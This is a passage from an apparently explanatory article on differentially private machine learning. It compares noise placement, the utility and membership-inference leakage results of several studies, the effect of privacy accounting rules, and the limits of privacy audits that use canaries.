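The limit is about 0.005 at ε = 0.01 and 0.46 at ε = 1. From ε = 10 upward, it rules out almost nothing.

### What the experiments found

For logistic regression at ε = 1, the utility losses were:

| Noise on | COVID-19 | LendingClub |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.201 | 0.665 (for ε below 1) |
| Objective | 0.145 | 0.368 |
| Gradients | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| Inputs | about 0 | 0.54 |
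| Predictions | about 0 | about 0 |

On CIFAR-10, output perturbation lost the most at every ε below 1,000. Objective perturbation lost between 0.23 and 0.25 at every ε up to 10, and prediction noise lost nothing at ε = 1 and above. On COVID-19, the differences had almost vanished by ε = 10.

Prediction noise also performed best for the networks. On CIFAR-10 it lost between 0.06 and 0.13 for ε up to 1 and almost nothing at higher ε, while input and gradient noise lost about 0.15 more at low ε. On COVID-19, gradient noise lost 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.07 at ε = 1. On LendingClub, for ε up to 1, input noise lost about 0.75 more than prediction noise, and gradient noise lost about 0.4 more.

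Leakage was small for logistic regression. Without privacy, the CIFAR-10 model leaked 0.12, and none of the five private versions leaked more than 0.06. Leakage varied more among the neural networks on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, gradient perturbation leaked 0.0097 and prediction perturbation leaked 0.032. At ε = 1,000, gradient perturbation leaked 0.060 and prediction perturbation still leaked 0.032. Input perturbation leaked up to 0.15 for ε below 100 and about 0.38 above that.

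Leakage under prediction noise was the same at ε = 1 and ε = 1,000, so the noise had no visible effect on the attack in that range. This is unsurprising, since the noise was the size of one vote and there were 40 teachers. Any protection therefore came from splitting the data.

Jarin and Eshete also count the members that the attack flags correctly. This count is misleading because it ignores the non-members flagged by mistake. An attacker who called every record a member would correctly flag all 15,000 CIFAR-10 members. With prediction noise on logistic regression, the attack flagged 10,368 of them, but at a leakage of 0.05 it must also have flagged about 9,600 of 15,000 non-members.

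### Results that do not fit the stated noise

At ε = 0.01, the noise should overwhelm most of what a model can learn from data of this size. Three of the results reported at the low end of the ε range are too good or too bad for the noise described.

Objective perturbation on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy loss of only about 0.25, which means an accuracy of 28%, where guessing gives 10%. For images with 3,072 pixel values, the formula of Chaudhuri and colleagues gives the random vector b a length of about 1.2 million, with a standard deviation of about 22,000 in any one direction. The gradients of 15,000 images, each of length at most 1, can add up to at most 15,000 in that direction, so the model should do little better than guessing.

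The network with prediction noise also had a utility loss of at most 0.13 on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.01, each vote count would get noise of scale 100, but there are only 40 votes. With no votes, each of the ten classes would win 10% of the time, and 40 votes for one class can raise its chance by a factor of at most e^0.4, to 15%. The utility loss would therefore be at least 0.62. A student model could average out some of this noise, but the method as described returns the noisy vote itself.

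For logistic regression on LendingClub, input perturbation leaked about 0.1 ± 0.05 for ε between 0.01 and 1, and nothing at higher ε. Lower ε means more noise, which should reduce leakage, and under the definition of differential privacy leakage can be at most 0.005 at ε = 0.01. With 25,000 members and as many non-members, chance would explain a deviation of about 0.005. Either the method didn't provide its stated ε, or the attack detected a difference between the two groups unrelated to training.

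Jarin and Eshete published their code as six notebooks, one for each combination of dataset and model type, so anyone can check which noise each run used.

### Where the ranking comes from

Prediction noise came first partly because its ε covers much less than the other methods' ε. It sets the noise on each vote count, at scale 1/ε, but doesn't limit the number of answers. By PATE's simplest accounting, each answer adds up to 2ε to the total privacy loss. Measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10 takes 15,000 answers, one per test image, so a stated ε of 1 becomes a total of 30,000. Even a stated ε of 0.01 becomes about 18 under advanced composition. Accounting for the teachers' agreement could lower these totals, but Jarin and Eshete didn't do it.

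The attack could not expose this weakness because it uses only one answer per record. For Gaussian noise of size σ on a quantity that one record can change by Δ, leakage is at most 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1. In the hospital example, with noise of 0.097 on one score and a sensitivity of 0.01, this limit is 0.04. If the hospital answered 100 nearly identical queries, adding independent noise of the same size to each, an attacker could average the answers and reach 0.39. With 10,000 queries, the attack would almost certainly succeed.

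van der Maaten and Hannun did count every answer against one total, and they got the opposite result, with noise on the scores performing poorly throughout. They also chose the ridge weight for each method separately, from 0.00001 to 0.5, whereas DP-UTIL used the same weak penalty for all.

That weak penalty is the main reason output perturbation came last. The sensitivity of output perturbation is 2/(nλ), which is 4 for COVID-19, 1.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for LendingClub, compared with 0.02 for replacing one of the hospital's patients. The weak penalty also hurts objective perturbation. With 5,000 records, Λ is 0.5, and the determinants in the privacy proof use 0.81 of the privacy budget. At ε = 1 this leaves 0.19 for the noise, so the noise has to be more than five times as large as under a strong penalty.

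Even this much output noise may be too little for the datasets with more than two classes. Van der Maaten and Hannun bound the slope of the multi-class logistic loss by √2, so the noise for a single model covering all the classes should be 1.4 times as large.

Utility loss makes tasks with few classes look easier. On COVID-19, which has two classes, random guessing is 50% accurate and has a utility loss of only 0.24. On CIFAR-10, guessing has a utility loss of 0.73. Objective perturbation's loss of 0.145 on COVID-19 is therefore about three-fifths of the loss from guessing, while its loss of 0.23 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 is only about a third. Jarin and Eshete conclude that objective perturbation suits two-class problems better, but relative to guessing, it did worse on COVID-19 than on CIFAR-10.

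The COVID-19 dataset is a poor test in any case, because Jarin and Eshete don't report what share of the patients belong to the larger class. The losses at ε = 1 correspond to accuracies of 52.8% for output perturbation, 56.5% for objective perturbation and 57.6% for gradient perturbation. If the larger class made up 58% of the patients, always guessing that class would beat all three. If it made up 66%, even the non-private model would have learned almost nothing.

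The baseline on CIFAR-10 is weak too. The DP-UTIL network reached 39% accuracy without any privacy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports that private networks had reached 60% by 2022 at ε of about 1, and more than 80% at ε of about 8. A private model may stay close to such a baseline because the baseline's accuracy is already low.

The guarantees behind the ε values also differ. The guarantee for objective perturbation has δ = 0 and covers replacing a record, and neither is true of DP-SGD with its usual accounting. On the COVID-19 dataset, δ was 0.0001 with n = 5,000 records, so δn was 0.5, far too high.

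### One ε, four amounts of noise

Jayaraman and Evans studied only gradient perturbation, but they showed how much protection can differ between models with the same stated ε. They used CIFAR-100 photographs, reduced to 50 features each, and shoppers' purchase histories, both with 100 classes. They trained logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 10,000 records from each dataset. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 at δ = 0.00001 and set the noise by four accounting rules. They clipped each record's gradient separately because clipping the gradient of a whole batch gave models that learned nothing useful even at ε = 100.

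On CIFAR-100, the results included these, with leakage measured by a shadow-model attack:

| Accounting | Logistic regression, utility loss at ε = 10 | Network, utility loss at ε = 1,000 | Network, leakage at ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Advanced composition | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Zero-concentrated (a ρ bound on all Rényi orders) | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.219 |
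| Rényi at the best order | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.277 |

The methods that added more noise leaked less. Advanced composition leaked the least, and it needs even more noise than basic composition once ε exceeds the number of passes over the data.

All four accounting rules prove the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee, but the looser ones overstate the privacy loss, so the trainer adds more noise than the stated ε requires. This is why Jayaraman and Evans, who compared the rules at equal ε, concluded that relaxed definitions improve accuracy but leak more. In their logistic regression results, Rényi accounting at ε = 10 and basic composition at ε = 500 gave practically the same model. Utility loss was 0.09 for the first and 0.10 for the second. When the attacker set the threshold to flag at most 5% of non-members, the attack flagged 329 members of one model's training set and 328 of the other's.

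Flagging 5% of all records at random would include about 500 of the 10,000 members, so 329 flagged members is not evidence of exposure. The logistic regression model without privacy had 704 members flagged, somewhat above chance. The neural network without privacy had 7,349, because it fit its training records perfectly but classified only 16.8% of new ones correctly. All the private networks in the study had far fewer members flagged, even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless.

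The accuracy results are less encouraging. Even with Rényi accounting, the private network on CIFAR-100 lost two-thirds of its accuracy at ε = 5 and about a quarter at ε = 1,000. Logistic regression on the same images lost 16% at ε = 5 and almost nothing at ε = 50.

### Early noise against late noise

Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020), in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, compared adding noise to the records, during training and to the finished model. They used CIFAR-100, purchase histories, Netflix film ratings and artificial data, with 2 to 200 classes and 10,000 training records. Their models were neural networks and naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates the mean and spread of each feature within each class and treats the features as independent. They attacked each model by guessing that the records on which it was most confident were in its training data.

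On the real datasets, utility loss started to fall sharply at an ε of about 100 with noise on the records, 1 with noise on the gradients and 0.1 with noise on the finished model. Adding noise at a later stage therefore reduced accuracy much less at the same ε. The attack began to work at an ε somewhere between 10 and 500 for noisy records, about 0.5 for noisy gradients and about 1 for the noisy finished model.

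The methods differ in more than where they add noise, though. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the gradients only for neural networks, and to the finished model only for naive Bayes. They also added enough Laplace noise to each record for a local guarantee. With 1,000 films rated from 0 to 5 and ε = 1, that means noise of scale 5,000 on every rating. They describe all their methods as giving the same mathematical guarantee with δ = 0, but the gradient method was DP-SGD, which needs a nonzero δ.

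Late noise did well partly because the weights of naive Bayes are averages and spreads, which one record among 10,000 barely changes. The trained weights of logistic regression can have a much larger sensitivity, as they did in DP-UTIL under the weak ridge penalty. Output noise therefore reduced utility the least in the naive Bayes study and the most in DP-UTIL.

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues recommend early noise when privacy requirements are strict, which seems to contradict their results. The recommendation rests on results at ε = 0.01, where networks trained on noisy records had the smallest utility loss. But those losses were 0.80 with 10 classes and 0.96 with 100, and they say losses that large make the models useless. At ε = 10, naive Bayes with late noise was the best choice for every number of classes, with losses between 0.04 and 0.14.

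The studies also disagree about the effect of the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly changed the ε at which accuracy collapsed. van der Maaten and Hannun trained on two to ten of the MNIST digits and found that the order of the methods stayed largely the same. DP-UTIL differs, at least partly because of how it measures utility loss.

### What a failed attack proves

An experiment tries a few attacks on a few datasets, so it can only show that the true ε is at least some value. If the measured leakage is a, then ε is at least about ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)). The highest leakage for neural networks in DP-UTIL, about 0.38, implies only that ε is at least 0.8, although the stated ε was above 100.

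The smaller differences between methods may be due to chance. If the attack's errors on 15,000 members and 15,000 non-members are independent, the leakage has a standard error of about 0.006. The leakage of 0.0097 for gradient noise at ε = 1 is less than two standard errors above zero.

An average can also hide the people at greatest risk. If an attack identified ten patients out of 10,000 with certainty and guessed about the others, the leakage would be about 0.001, even though those ten patients would have no privacy. Records with unusual features or wrong labels are the most likely to be identified, because a model has to memorise them to fit them.

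A stronger attack can reveal more leakage from the same model. Jayaraman and Evans also tried an attack by Yeom and colleagues, which labels a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. This attack needs the record's true label and the average training loss, but no shadow models. For the network trained with Rényi accounting at ε = 1,000, the measured leakage was 0.399 with this attack and 0.277 with the shadow-model attack. The MemGuard defense similarly stopped one kind of attack but not another.

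### Privacy audits

Privacy audits are designed to find the worst case. The auditor picks a record that the model is likely to memorise, called a canary, such as a photograph with a wrong label. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without it, and tries to tell the two groups apart. The error rates give a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

TPR is the share of models with the canary that the auditor correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of models without it that the auditor wrongly identifies as having it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) counts a lower bound above the claimed ε, or above the claimed δ at a fixed ε, as evidence that the method breaks its guarantee.

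The number of models limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can show. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, which takes a lot of compute for neural networks, and never makes a mistake. At 95% confidence, the true FPR could still be 0.003 and the true TPR 0.997, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 5.8.

Small values of ε are hard to confirm for a different reason. In the hospital's output perturbation, with σ = 0.097, fewer than one model in a million would be more than e^0.5 times as likely with a given patient's record as without it. An auditor who trained thousands of models would probably never see one. The common outcomes differ so little that detecting even the largest possible leakage of 0.04 would take about 1,200 models trained with the record and 1,200 without it. Auditors therefore often fit a Gaussian curve to the common outcomes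 and use it to estimate how likely the rare ones are. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* warns that this shortcut can inflate the estimate and sometimes lacks formal justification.

Under strong assumptions about the attacker, some audits of DP-SGD have certified lower bounds within about 30% of the proven ε. The strongest audits let the attacker choose the canary's gradient directly. Later audits got similar results when the attacker saw only the final model, including one that used an ordinary image as the canary. Tighter accounting therefore can't lower the proven ε of DP-SGD much in general, though the true ε of a particular network may still be much smaller.

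Newer methods need less computation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits a single training run with many canaries. Earlier one-run audits turned each canary into a yes-or-no guess, which loses information. The new method adds up the canaries' signals instead. The sum is approximately Gaussian, which gives a tighter lower bound on ε from the same run, but the auditor has to see inside the training process. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a test that updates its lower bound after each output. The test caught DP-SGD implementations that were not private, and its bound for them kept rising over 2,500 observations. For a private implementation with ε = 2.75, the bound rose slowly because the evidence against each smaller ε was weak.

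A defence can also make audits fail without strengthening the proven guarantee. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter to DP-SGD that periodically drops the highest-scoring records in each class, such as those with large gradients or badly wrong predictions. Because each score depends only on the record and the private model, two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after each loses its top k records, so the proven ε stays the same. Audits with planted images gave lower bounds on ε close to zero for the filtered models, which lost almost no accuracy.

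The paper suggests that either the filtered method has a much smaller ε than the theory predicts or current audits miss some of its privacy leakage. This kind of filter removes mislabelled canaries, so the result doesn't show how well it protects someone whose record looks normal. However, the filter also lowered the bounds in experiments with canaries built to evade it.

The same paper notes that existing audits have almost entirely targeted DP-SGD, so there is much less such evidence for the other four places. For logistic regression, the hospital could quickly retrain its model thousands of times for an audit. An audit on its own patients would probably understate the worst-case leakage for output perturbation, because their records add curvature. With the curvature of 125 estimated earlier, the best possible attack reaches a leakage of about 0.02 instead of 0.04. To test the guarantee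 itself, the auditor would have to build a dataset whose records add no curvature.
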